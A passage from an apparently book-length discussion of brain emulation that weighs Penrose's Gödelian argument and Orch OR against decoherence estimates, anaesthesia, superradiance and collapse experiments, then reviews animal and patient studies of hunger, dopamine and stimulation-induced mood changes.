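Penrose answers by limiting the reasoner's assertions to statements that a particular computation never stops. He imagines a reasoner that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true, and that is privately certain it never errs. H is not such a statement, so the reasoner never has to assert it and no contradiction arises.

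This deals with H, but someone who thinks people are computable can still reject step 2. Mathematicians have good reason to trust their methods, but the argument requires them to be certain, with no possibility of error. A computable reasoner that was very confident of its own soundness, but not certain, would not reach the contradiction. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes McCullough's conclusion that the argument reveals a limit on how well we can reason about our own reasoning, not a disadvantage of computers relative to people.

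In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman identified technical mistakes in the book, including in its treatment of omega-consistency, a stronger condition than consistency. Penrose accepted the corrections but said that they left his reasoning intact, and he regretted that Feferman hadn't criticised the central chapter in detail. Feferman did not defend computationalism, but he thought much of Penrose's effort was wasted.

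In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion: either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes Gödel rejected the second option, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Krajewski (2020) likewise concludes in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that the mind is not a machine.

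### Ideal mathematicians and actual people

Mathematicians make mistakes. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose replies that such errors can be corrected, and that Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of the successful 1976 proof. His argument concerns what people could establish in principle, given enough time and care. He says that calling even this ideal reasoning unsound would undermine all the science that depends on mathematics.

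An emulation, however, copies an actual person. The woman in the example gets tired, makes mistakes and will never consider most of mathematics, so a program could match her without matching an ideal mathematician. Penrose grants that it may seem reasonable to think actual mathematicians are computational even if their ideal is not, but he asks how they could then strive towards a non-computable ideal. Computers can approximate such ideals too. No program can determine for every program whether it stops, but a program that tries many methods of proof can settle many cases.

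A cruder objection is that everything a person says or does is finite, so some program could reproduce it from a stored list. Penrose rightly considers this irrelevant. A program could also reproduce any finite set of astronomical observations from a list, but we would learn nothing from the list about what moves the planets. An emulation is supposed to calculate what a person would do in new situations, so its defenders need to claim more than the existence of such a list.

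### Why Penrose turns to physics

If the argument worked, the physics of the brain would have to include some process that no computer could calculate, because brains are physical. Standard models of neurons contain no such process, since they are algorithmic apart from any random input. Penrose therefore looks for a gap in known physics and thinks he has found one in quantum mechanics.

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states. Left alone, it changes smoothly and predictably according to the Schrödinger equation. Under the standard rules, measuring it replaces the superposition with a single random outcome. Measuring devices also consist of quantum particles, so it is unclear why they should follow a different rule. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, call this conflict the measurement problem. Their answer is objective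 reduction, in which gravity makes superpositions collapse without an observer.

The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed a similar scheme. The expected time before collapse is

τ ≈ ħ / E_G,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the superposed arrangements of mass. For an object in two places at once, it is roughly the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart against their mutual gravity alone. More mass, or a wider separation up to a point, means a larger E_G and a faster collapse. An isolated electron could stay in superposition practically forever, but a cat could not.

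The theory also needs a place in the brain for this to happen. Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, read *The Emperor's New Mind* and proposed microtubules, cylinders 25 nanometres wide that help give cells their shape and carry materials around inside them. They are made of a protein called tubulin, and a neuron contains about a billion units of it. In Orch OR, electrical or magnetic states of many tubulins enter a joint superposition, which cellular processes "orchestrate" until it collapses. According to the theory, the outcome affects whether the neuron fires, and the collapse is itself a moment of experience. Hameroff and Penrose give the example of 40 conscious moments a second. Setting τ to a fortieth of a second in the formula gives an E_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. The next section covers whether superpositions could last that long in warm, wet tissue.

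The formula gives the time at which a collapse should occur, but Penrose's argument needs the choice of outcome to be non-computable. He expects non-computability to enter there, but says the theory that would describe it has yet to be discovered. In Diósi's related scheme the outcome is random, and Penrose calls his own reasons for expecting more than randomness "far from conclusive". An experiment could therefore confirm the collapse time without supporting the claim that thought is non-computable. Rucker (2020) argues in *A Note on the Lucas Argument* that the logical argument and the idea of a quantum brain are separate issues, so either could fail without the other.

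### Three ways a brain could be quantum

People who say that the brain is "too quantum to upload" may mean that it uses quantum effects that are hard for a computer to calculate, that it uses effects no computer can calculate, or that no scanner can read the brain's state. These three claims would have very different consequences for an emulation.

#### Computable quantum effects

All chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, so the brain uses it in a trivial sense. A model can usually include these effects as measured reaction rates and binding strengths. If large numbers of particles in the brain shared a superposition, an ordinary computer could still calculate their behaviour to any accuracy, but it might need an impossible amount of time or memory. A general description of n two-state units takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 units would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.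 As Sandberg and Bostrom note, a process can be computable in principle without being feasible to compute. A quantum computer might need less time and memory.

Microtubules would take a lot of computing power to emulate even without superpositions. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a billion tubulins switching ten million times a second could perform 10¹⁶ operations a second in one neuron, as many as they attribute to the whole brain when they count only signals at synapses. An emulation that had to include the tubulins' operations would need about a hundred billion times as much computing power as one that included only those signals. With that power, it would lose nothing that matters to drives. Its random outcomes would differ from the original's, but the woman would still do one of the things she might have done anyway.

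#### Non-computable quantum effects

If collapse is non-computable, more computing power wouldn't let a computer simulate it. A standard quantum computer couldn't simulate it either, because an ordinary computer can calculate everything a quantum computer does, though perhaps very slowly. Penrose thinks the missing theory must go beyond even "oracle" machines, imaginary computers that can look up whether any ordinary program stops.

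A modeller would have to replace the real outcomes of quantum collapse in the brain with random numbers or a computable rule, and the copy would lose whatever the real outcomes had contributed, which on Penrose's view includes understanding. The copy could lose more than that, because he suggests that a single collapse might adjust synapses across thousands of neurons. Someone could still, in principle, build an artificial brain from parts whose quantum states collapsed in the right way, but it would not be an emulation on a computer.

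#### States that no scanner can copy

A brain could follow computable laws and still be impossible to copy exactly. Measuring an unknown quantum state generally disturbs it and reveals only part of it. The no-cloning theorem adds that no machine can duplicate an arbitrary unknown state. Suppose a machine could copy two states, a and b, so that "a, blank" became "a, a" and "b, blank" became "b, b". Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a superposition of inputs leads to the same superposition of outputs. Leaving out the scale factors, the input a + b would therefore produce

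aa + bb,

whereas two real copies of a + b would be

(a + b)(a + b) = aa + ab + ba + bb.

In the notation of the previous section, the copy's rule F could be perfect, but nobody could set its starting state X(0) to match the original's exactly. The mismatch would probably have little effect on drives. The no-cloning theorem allows copying of states that a measurement can reliably tell apart, which is why computers can copy files. The number of receptors on a cell and the amount of leptin in the blood are information of this kind. The brain's exact quantum state also changes constantly while a person remains hungry.

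The exception would be a lasting trait stored in a protected quantum state. Hameroff and Penrose mention that the spins of atomic nuclei can stay isolated from their surroundings for long periods. But when they discuss how microtubules might hold memories, they describe an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to tubulin, and a sufficiently good scan could in principle detect those groups. The no-cloning theorem also doesn't forbid moving a quantum state. Quantum teleportation does this by destroying the state in the original, so it could at most transfer a person to suitable quantum hardware, not duplicate them.

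### What the argument implies for hunger, fear and mood

Penrose says he has been able to argue for non-computable ingredients only in human understanding. He believes they are also essential to other aspects of the conscious mind, but doesn't see how to say much that is scientifically useful about awareness or free will.

The argument does not seem to extend to hunger. It relies on a class of questions whose right answers people can supposedly recognise and no algorithm can. Hunger in the functional sense doesn't require answering such questions, and nothing in Gödel's theorem prevents a computer from calculating how hunger rises and falls. The same is true of a low mood or fear at a loud noise.

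Orch OR covers more than the logical argument does. Hameroff and Penrose say that consciousness includes feelings, choice and control of voluntary behaviour, and Interalia Magazine's *Is your brain really a computer, or is it a quantum orchestra*, an article on Hameroff's research, lists emotions among the things to be explained. They come closest to discussing drives when they describe *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that finds food and mates without any synapses. They suspect that its microtubules process information. Penrose doesn't claim that single cells are conscious, but he finds it very hard to explain such behaviour in conventional physical terms. But the argument from Gödel is about proving theorems, which a *Paramecium* doesn't do, so it gives no reason to think that the organism's search for food is non-computable.

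The theory also leaves room for drives that operate without consciousness. Hameroff and Penrose accept that perception and behaviour sometimes run on "auto-pilot", and Penrose says he left the unconscious out of *Shadows of the Mind* because he had nothing to contribute on it. Hunger can make people irritable before they notice they are hungry. Even if Orch OR were true, a computer might reproduce that effect without reproducing the feeling of hunger. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to experience any more than computations should.

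Some human drives, however, depend on understanding. The woman's fear of dying again requires her to understand that the operator could switch her off, and her worry about her children requires some idea of what their lives are like without her. If Penrose were right about understanding, her copy might still get hungry and flinch at a loud noise, but it might not fear a danger, such as being switched off, that takes understanding to recognize.

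## Measurements of quantum effects in neurons

Orch OR requires superpositions in microtubules to last until gravity collapses them, which takes 25 milliseconds in Hameroff and Penrose's example of 40 conscious moments a second. If the surroundings destroy a superposition sooner, the non-computable choice that Penrose expects during gravitational collapse never happens.

### How long a superposition could last

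Decoherence is the loss of a superposition through interaction with the surroundings. If a grain of dust in water were in two places at once, a centimetre apart, a single water molecule bouncing off the grain would be enough to end the superposition for all practical purposes. The molecule would move away differently depending on where the grain was, so it would carry away a record of the grain's position. This would happen even though the molecule is far too light to noticeably slow the grain.

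Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly this would happen in a brain. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane and the voltage rises from about −0.07 to +0.03 volts. From this change and the size of a typical nerve fibre, he calculated that about a million ions cross. A neuron that was both firing and resting would therefore have a million ions on both sides of a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick. If each ion collides with something Λ times a second, a superposition of N ions lasts about

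τ ≈ 1 / (NΛ),

because a collision with any one of them is enough to destroy it. This comes to about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whether the ions collide with water molecules or with other ions. The electrical pull of nearby ions would by itself destroy the superposition in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A neuron takes 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds to fire, so the superposition would disappear at least 10¹⁵ times too quickly to matter.

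For microtubules, Tegmark considered a "kink", a boundary that travels along the tube between two stretches with opposite electrical polarisation. He calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds, even when he ignored collisions with water and counted only the pull of the nearest ion. Orch OR requires coherence to last 25 milliseconds, more than a hundred billion times longer.

Tegmark also argues that finding a longer-lived quantum process elsewhere in the brain wouldn't make consciousness quantum. If experience depends on which neurons fire, the process would have to affect neurons to influence experience, and it would decohere as soon as it did. This seems right, but a quantum process could finish before it affects any neurons and then pass on its result, just as a quantum computer can show its answer on an ordinary screen.

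Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accept the estimate for neurons and say that no current quantum theory of the brain relies on such superpositions. They object to the estimate for microtubules because Orch OR contains no kinks. Its superpositions are of two shapes of the tubulin protein, whose atomic nuclei shift by only about their own width, a few millionths of a nanometre. Tegmark's formula is

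τ ≈ 4πε₀ a³ √(mkT) / (N q² s),

where a is the distance to the nearest ion, m is that ion's mass, T is the temperature, N is the number of charges of size q in the superposition, and s is the distance between the superposed positions. (ε₀ and k are physical constants.) Tegmark took s to be at least 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule. Hagan and colleagues make it about ten million times smaller, which makes τ ten million times longer. They also treat tubulin as a dipole, a separated pair of opposite charges, and allow for the way the surrounding fluid weakens electric forces. Their result is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

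That is still at least 250 times shorter than 25 milliseconds. To close the gap, they assume that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and helps order the water around them, keeping disturbances hundreds of nanometres away. This raises the estimate to between 10 and 100 milliseconds. They add that a cell's chemical energy might sustain the quantum state, as a power supply sustains the light in a laser at room temperature. They cite evidence for actin gels and ordered water in cells, but not for shielding on this scale.

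The revised figure has other problems. The tiny s describes how far the nuclei move, but nearby ions respond to charge. If tubulin's two shapes also place electrons differently, their effects on the surroundings could differ much more than s implies. The calculation also appears to use the dipole of a single tubulin, whereas a collapse after 25 milliseconds needs about 20 billion tubulins, according to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review by Ma and Wang (2026). Larger superpositions generally decohere faster.

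Hagan and colleagues' best criticism may be that Tegmark's formula predicts shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, although quantum states generally last longer in the cold. But, as they acknowledge, their modified formula has the same defect, so the criticism also casts doubt on their own figures. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives two more estimates for microtubules, 10⁻⁹ seconds for interactions with ions and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for interactions with dipoles. The estimates evidently depend heavily on the assumptions behind them.

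Ma and Wang report that, since 2014, versions of Orch OR have allowed the superposition to collapse after only 10⁻⁷ seconds, less time than earlier versions required. A faster collapse needs more tubulins, in this case about 10¹⁵, or one in every ten thousand in the brain, so the superposition must extend over far more of the brain. The theory must also explain how ten million collapses a second produce perceptions that last several hundred milliseconds. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that the explanation is slow "beats" between microtubules that vibrate at slightly different frequencies, like the throbbing of two nearly matched musical notes.

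Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, defends the theory on another ground, arguing that Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium, in which a living thing would be dead. Cells constantly take in energy, but they don't necessarily use it to preserve superpositions. Wiest also cites a later calculation that included the energy supply and found the brain too cold for a stable quantum state of the proposed kind, though he notes that it modelled a one-dimensional chain rather than a tube. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a sceptical review by physicists, accepts Tegmark's estimates. Tegmark's figure of 10⁻¹³ seconds probably doesn't apply to Orch OR as its proponents describe it, but they haven't shown that the superpositions they propose would last long enough.

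### Anaesthesia and microtubules

Proponents have also sought experimental evidence, particularly from anaesthetics. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* argues that anaesthesia is especially informative because it suppresses experience but spares other brain functions. If anaesthetics work by disturbing quantum states in microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay their effect.

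Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested whether a cancer drug that reaches the brain and stabilizes microtubules would delay unconsciousness under anaesthesia. They put eight male rats in a chamber with 4% isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and timed how long each took to lose the reflex to turn over when laid on its back, the usual stand-in for loss of consciousness in rodents. After three to six sessions per rat, they injected the drug and continued testing every two days. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex after the drug (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight were slower.

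The main weakness is that every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so the rats may simply have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that tolerance could explain 40 of the 69 seconds of delay. When they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the delay fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, so 40 seconds of tolerance could explain most or all of it. They consider 40 seconds an overestimate, because four other rats that never received the drug seemed, if anything, to succumb faster when sessions were two days apart. But over about 70 days of sessions, those four rats came to take 69 seconds longer to succumb. A group that received dummy injections on the same schedule as the drugged rats would have made the result much easier to interpret.

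Ma and Wang say that a study in mice broadly replicated the result with different microtubule drugs. *Conscious active inference II*, a later paper from the laboratory that ran the rat study, calls the mouse result dramatic confirmation. Ma and Wang still want larger studies in independent laboratories that publish their plans in advance. The evidence from people is mixed. Surgical patients who had received chemotherapy with microtubule-stabilising drugs needed more opioids than other patients, and their blood pressure rose more when the surgeon cut. However, Khan and colleagues note that the two groups did not differ significantly in heart rate or in the amount of anaesthetic they received.

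Even if the delay is real, it could have a classical cause. Neurons use microtubules as tracks for carrying materials to synapses, so a drug that stiffens the tracks might alter signalling. Khan and colleagues accept that this is conceivable, but note that other researchers have traced isoflurane's effect on synapses mainly to a synaptic protein and to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Anaesthetics can also affect microtubules through ordinary biochemistry. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes experiments in which anaesthetics chemically altered tau, a protein that helps stabilise microtubules.

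Isoflurane has several other targets. It strengthens the effect of GABA, a transmitter that inhibits neurons, and activates neurons in the hypothalamus that promote sleep. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports another target, a calcium channel inside cells. The study used mice bred to have a version of the channel that does not respond to the gas.

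Wiest thinks one main target for anaesthetics would explain the evidence better than many. The potency of anaesthetic gases closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil, a pattern called the Meyer–Overton correlation. Half a dose of one gas plus half a dose of another also works roughly as well as a full dose of either, even when the two have very different effects on the same ion channel. Wiest cites a modelling study in which binding to tubulin predicted the potency of several gases. He accepts that GABA receptors contribute too, because mice without working GABA receptors are somewhat resistant to isoflurane.

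These arguments give some reason to think that anaesthetics act on microtubules, but not that they act on superpositions in them. Wiest adds that the same vapours slow or stop movement in plants and single-celled organisms, which have microtubules but no neurons. This seems to weaken his case, because a gas that stops a single cell from moving may just be interfering with the cell's machinery. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* reports a similar objection from Baars and Edelman, who note that microtubules are also found in parts of the brain not associated with conscious experience.

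### Light from tryptophan networks

Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Under the right conditions, many such molecules share the absorbed energy and emit light together, faster than any would alone, an effect called superradiance. According to Khan and colleagues, *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (2023) predicted superradiance in microtubules and then observed it at room temperature, and the effect grew stronger as the microtubules joined into larger structures. Ma and Wang describe networks of tens of thousands of tryptophans. The assembled microtubules re-emitted a larger fraction of the light they absorbed, which was the measurable sign of superradiance.

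A related experiment measured how far the absorbed energy travels between tryptophans. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distance as 6.6 nanometres in microtubules in solution. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened it to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively. Ma and Wang think random hopping from one molecule to the next can't easily explain the 6.6-nanometre distance, and that quantum spreading is a more natural explanation.

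These are probably real quantum effects, but they fall far short of what Orch OR needs. A distance of 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit, about 8 nanometres, whereas the theory needs a joint state of billions of units. The experimenters attributed the anaesthetics' effect to a change in how the surrounding material screens electric forces, which requires no collapse. Superradiance has a classical counterpart, since radio antennas radiate more strongly when they oscillate in step. The experimenters also supplied the ultraviolet light. Ma and Wang caution that most of this evidence comes from outside the living brain.

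Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group applied electromagnetic signals to living neurons in a dish, using frequencies at which microtubules resonate, and reported changes in the neurons' voltage and firing. If other laboratories can reproduce this, it would be important for emulation, because a model that left out microtubules might get the firing wrong. But resonance needn't be a quantum effect, and an ordinary computer can model classical resonance, such as that of a wine glass.

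### Xenon isotopes and brain scans

Xenon is an anaesthetic gas with several isotopes, which have the same number of electrons but different nuclei. Some of these nuclei have spin, a quantum property that makes them act as tiny magnets. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in mice in which isotopes with nuclear spin were less effective anaesthetics than those without it. Differences in how easily an electric field distorts the atoms did not explain the result. Khan and colleagues don't give the number of mice or the size of the difference in effectiveness.

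This may be the hardest of the results to explain classically, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A classical explanation would have to rely on their slightly different masses, or on some error in the doses or measurements. Even if nuclear spin is responsible, microtubules and gravity may not be involved. Nuclear magnetism can affect some chemical reactions by acting on the spins of electrons, and Ma and Wang mention a spin-based mechanism that may help birds sense magnetic fields. An emulation could include an effect like this as a change in a reaction rate.

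Wiest considers a set of brain scans more direct evidence. Using an unusual MRI method, researchers recorded a signal that resembled the brain's electrical response to heartbeats. The signal differed between sleep and waking and correlated with short-term memory. They concluded that some process in the brain must be entangled, meaning that its parts share one quantum state. A critic disputed this, though Wiest says the critic offered no classical explanation. One possible classical explanation is the heartbeat itself, which moves blood and brain tissue during a scan.

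### The search for collapse by gravity

Physicists have also tested the idea that gravity causes collapse without using brains. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) looked for radiation predicted by Diósi's version of the theory. In this version, random collapses constantly jostle every particle slightly, which makes charged particles emit radiation. The theory spreads each particle's mass over a distance R₀, because a mass concentrated at a point would have infinite gravitational energy. The predicted radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, so a smaller R₀ means a stronger signal.

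The experiment used a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks nearly all cosmic rays. In about 62 days it recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range, compared with the 506 the team expected from known radioactivity. The team found no convincing sign of collapse and concluded that R₀ must be larger than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. Penrose had proposed setting R₀ to the actual spread of the nuclei in the material, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres for the germanium crystal. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) gives a conversion factor that implies this value would have produced roughly 140,000 extra events.

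Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and other members of the original team, explain that the experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's random dynamics with Penrose's choice of R₀. Later searches support this, and the strictest, from the XENONnT dark-matter detector, puts R₀ above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. None of them tested Penrose's formula for the collapse time alone, because he never specified a process that would produce radiation. Theories in which the random jostling is weaker at high frequencies could also survive if they agree with other experiments. A direct test would put a small mirror in a superposition and watch it collapse, but isolating the mirror well enough is still very difficult.

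The results make it harder to combine Orch OR with Diósi's dynamics. In Hagan and colleagues' version of Orch OR, nuclei shift by about their own width. If R₀ is some 100,000 times larger than that, such a shift hardly changes how the spread-out mass is distributed, so the gravitational energy would be much smaller and the collapse much slower. Keeping only Penrose's formula avoids this problem but leaves Orch OR without an account of how the collapse happens.

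### Could a computer emulate quantum microtubules?

Suppose the proponents are right about superpositions but the outcomes of collapse are merely random. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain contains 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each stored one quantum bit, a unit that can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, and all of them shared one quantum state, a classical computer would in general need 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ numbers to describe it, more than any physically possible classical computer could store. A quantum computer could represent the state with only 10¹⁶ quantum bits, because its bits can be in a joint superposition too. Such a machine is far beyond present engineering but possible in principle. If superpositions never extended beyond a single cell, 10¹¹ linked quantum computers with 130,000 quantum bits each would be enough.

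The figure of 10¹⁶ is very rough. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre of cross-section, an average length of 769 micrometres, and neurons that fill a thirtieth of the brain. For a brain of 1.4 litres, these numbers seem to give only about 4 × 10¹¹ microtubules, which would still be far too many for a classical computer to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom also doubt that microtubules compute on anything like this scale. Neurons use a lot of energy, so if each had that much computing power, it would be odd for animals to have evolved large brains.

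### From a quantum effect to a drive

Finding superradiance in a living neuron would show that a computer could not reproduce the woman's hunger only if someone also showed that the effect changes which neurons fire, that its outcomes follow a non-computable rule, and that those outcomes help determine whether she wants food.

None of these experiments measured a drive. The rat study timed a reflex, and an unconscious rat doesn't look for food however the anaesthetic works, so a delay of about a minute isn't specific evidence about hunger. A more relevant experiment would disrupt the quantum effect without affecting the microtubules' ordinary functions, and measure how much the animals ate or how hard they worked for food. This would be difficult with anaesthetics because they bind to many proteins.

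Non-computability would be even harder to demonstrate, because a non-computable sequence of outcomes might look like chance. The evidence would have to be indirect, perhaps from confirming other predictions of the theory Penrose still hopes for. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if attempts at emulation kept failing for no other apparent reason, this would be some evidence that brains do something ordinary computers can't. But no model of a mammal's brain is yet complete enough for its failure to be such evidence.

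## Experiments that switch drives and moods on and off

Better evidence about drives comes from experiments that change one thing in a living brain, such as the firing of a small group of cells or the supply of one chemical. If switching on one kind of neuron makes a well-fed mouse eat, those neurons help cause eating, and a copy without them would probably get hunger wrong. Most of these experiments used mice or rats, and several of the human cases are single patients, so what they imply for the woman's copy depends on how much her brain works like theirs.

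### Hunger and thirst in mice

AgRP neurons are a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. They are named after agouti-related peptide, one of three chemicals they release that can affect feeding. They become more active the longer a mouse goes without food, partly because of changes in hormones such as leptin.

*Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice* (Krashes, Koda and colleagues, 2011) tested whether this activity causes hunger. The researchers used a virus to add an engineered receptor to AgRP neurons only. The receptor responds to a drug called CNO, which they describe as otherwise inert, so injecting CNO made the neurons fire. For comparison, the same mice received salt water on other days, and some of their littermates received the virus but could not make the receptor.

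The researchers injected well-fed mice during the day, when mice normally eat little. In the next half hour, the mice with the receptor ate nearly four times as much as the controls. They also worked for food. Each pellet required three more nose pokes than the one before, and the stimulated mice gave up at about the same number of pokes as mice that had fasted for 24 hours. With no food in the cage, they moved around for hours, digging and visiting the places where food usually was. This extra activity disappeared when food was available.

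Mice injected twice a day for five days gained 4.6 grams, 2.9 grams of it fat, and lost all of it within five days of the last dose. A second version of the receptor, which quiets the neurons, made mice eat less at nightfall, when they normally eat most. The groups were small, with four to twelve mice each, but the effects were large and reversible.

*AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports a separate experiment that used light instead of a drug. Activating only 800 AGRP neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes, without any training. They ate more when the light reached more neurons, flashed faster or stayed on longer. They ate but did not drink, so the neurons were not just making them generally excited. A few hundred cells can therefore strongly affect a drive, which is another reason to doubt models that average over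 groups of neurons.

Adult mice stop eating and starve when these neurons are killed, but mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally. The review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that some of the neurons' connections form only about a week after birth, which leaves time for the brain to develop in another way. The adult result seems more relevant to an emulation, which would copy a fully developed brain. However, killing the cells in adults also provokes a reaction in the surrounding tissue, which could be part of why the mice stop eating.

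Thirst has a similar switch. Two of the small brain areas that regulate it lack a blood-brain barrier, so their cells can sense the body's water balance directly. In one of them, the subfornical organ, a group of excitatory neurons becomes active when an animal needs water. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* cites several experiments showing that these neurons are necessary and sufficient for drinking.

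It is less clear how the firing of such cells makes an animal eat or drink. One possibility is that the firing is unpleasant and the animal eats or drinks to stop it. Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found that mice avoided activation of their AgRP neurons. The mice also came to prefer flavours and places they had experienced while researchers silenced those neurons. Mice also learned to avoid whatever accompanied the activation of thirst neurons.

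But relief can't be the whole explanation. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers stimulated AgRP neurons for an hour with no food in the cage, then switched off the light and gave the mice food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after an overnight fast, even though the artificial firing had already stopped and eating could not relieve it. Both accounts may be partly right. Hunger could teach an animal where to find food by being unpleasant, and also make food more attractive.

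Avoidance is itself a behaviour, however, so it is only indirect evidence that hunger feels bad to a mouse.

### Dopamine, wanting and liking

In the 1990s Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington bred mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. The pups seem normal at first, but within a few weeks they barely move, stop eating and drinking, and starve with food in front of them. A daily injection of levodopa, the substance from which neurons make dopamine, keeps them alive. They are active and eat for several hours after each injection, then stop as the drug wears off.

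These mice can still swallow, and though they drink little, they still prefer sugar water to plain water. They mostly lack the impulse to go and get it. The experiment can't fully separate this lack of impulse from their general difficulty in moving, since an animal that hardly moves will also eat little. Later work showed that the location of the dopamine matters. Restoring it only in the upper part of the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain that helps select actions, was enough for the mice to feed themselves.

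These mice closely resemble the "sickly sloth" that Mandelbaum expects from an upload that copies only the brain's wiring. An emulation with every synapse in place but its dopamine variable stuck at zero might also fail to eat food in front of it. Its builders could presumably correct this by setting the variable properly, much as levodopa corrects it in the mice.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains such results by separating "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. He measures liking by filming an animal's face rather than relying on how much it eats. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in rats' striatum. The rats would no longer feed themselves, but they licked their lips as much as before when the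 researchers put sugar solution in their mouths.

In another experiment, mutant mice with unusually high dopamine pursued sweet food more eagerly than ordinary mice but showed no more signs of enjoying it. By contrast, injecting an opioid drug into a spot of about a cubic millimetre in a rat's striatum increased the lip-licking. Wanting and liking therefore depend partly on different chemicals acting in different places, so a faulty emulation could have one without the other. The woman's copy, for example, might crave food but not enjoy it. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks because the facial reaction may or may not come with a conscious feeling.

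Evidence in people comes from Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly, and some of them develop impulse-control disorders. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported surveying 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. Of the patients taking an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9% of the others.

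The survey doesn't prove that the drugs caused the difference, because doctors had not assigned them at random and the patients answered only once. But the compulsions often fade after doctors reduce the dose, so the drugs probably do cause them. The other 83% of patients on agonists had none of the four problems, so the drug's effect must depend heavily on the patient. An emulation of a patient would therefore need to include both the right dose and whatever made that patient's brain vulnerable or resistant.

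### Sudden despair, shame and fear in patients

Electrical stimulation can change a person's mood within seconds, and unlike a mouse, the person can describe the change. *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani, Damier and colleagues, 1999) describes a 65-year-old woman with no history of depression who received electrodes to treat her Parkinson's disease. Ten days after the operation, doctors tested each of the four contacts on each electrode to find the one that best relieved her stiffness and tremor.

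When the doctors switched on the lowest contact on the left, her face showed deep sadness within five seconds. She began to cry and said that she no longer wished to live and that everything was useless. They kept the current on for seven minutes. Less than 90 seconds after they turned it off, the despair had gone, and for the next five minutes she was slightly elated, joking with the examiner and pulling his tie. She remembered the whole episode afterwards.

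The team repeated the test on two days about three weeks after surgery, once when her medication had worn off and once after a dose of levodopa. The despair returned both times. It did not appear when they pretended to switch on the current, and she didn't know which tests were real. The contact that triggered it was just 2 millimetres below the ones that relieved her symptoms without affecting her mood.

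This is strong evidence that the current caused the despair in this woman, but none of the clinic's other 19 patients reacted this way. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that small differences in anatomy or electrode position might explain this. They could not identify the nerve fibres responsible, though they doubt that a shortage of dopamine was involved, because her mood stayed normal when her Parkinson's symptoms were at their worst. They tentatively suggest that the current disturbed GABA-releasing neurons that connect to the frontal cortex through the thalamus. A brain scan during a later, milder episode showed more blood flow in areas including part of the left frontal cortex and the amygdala, a region involved in fear.

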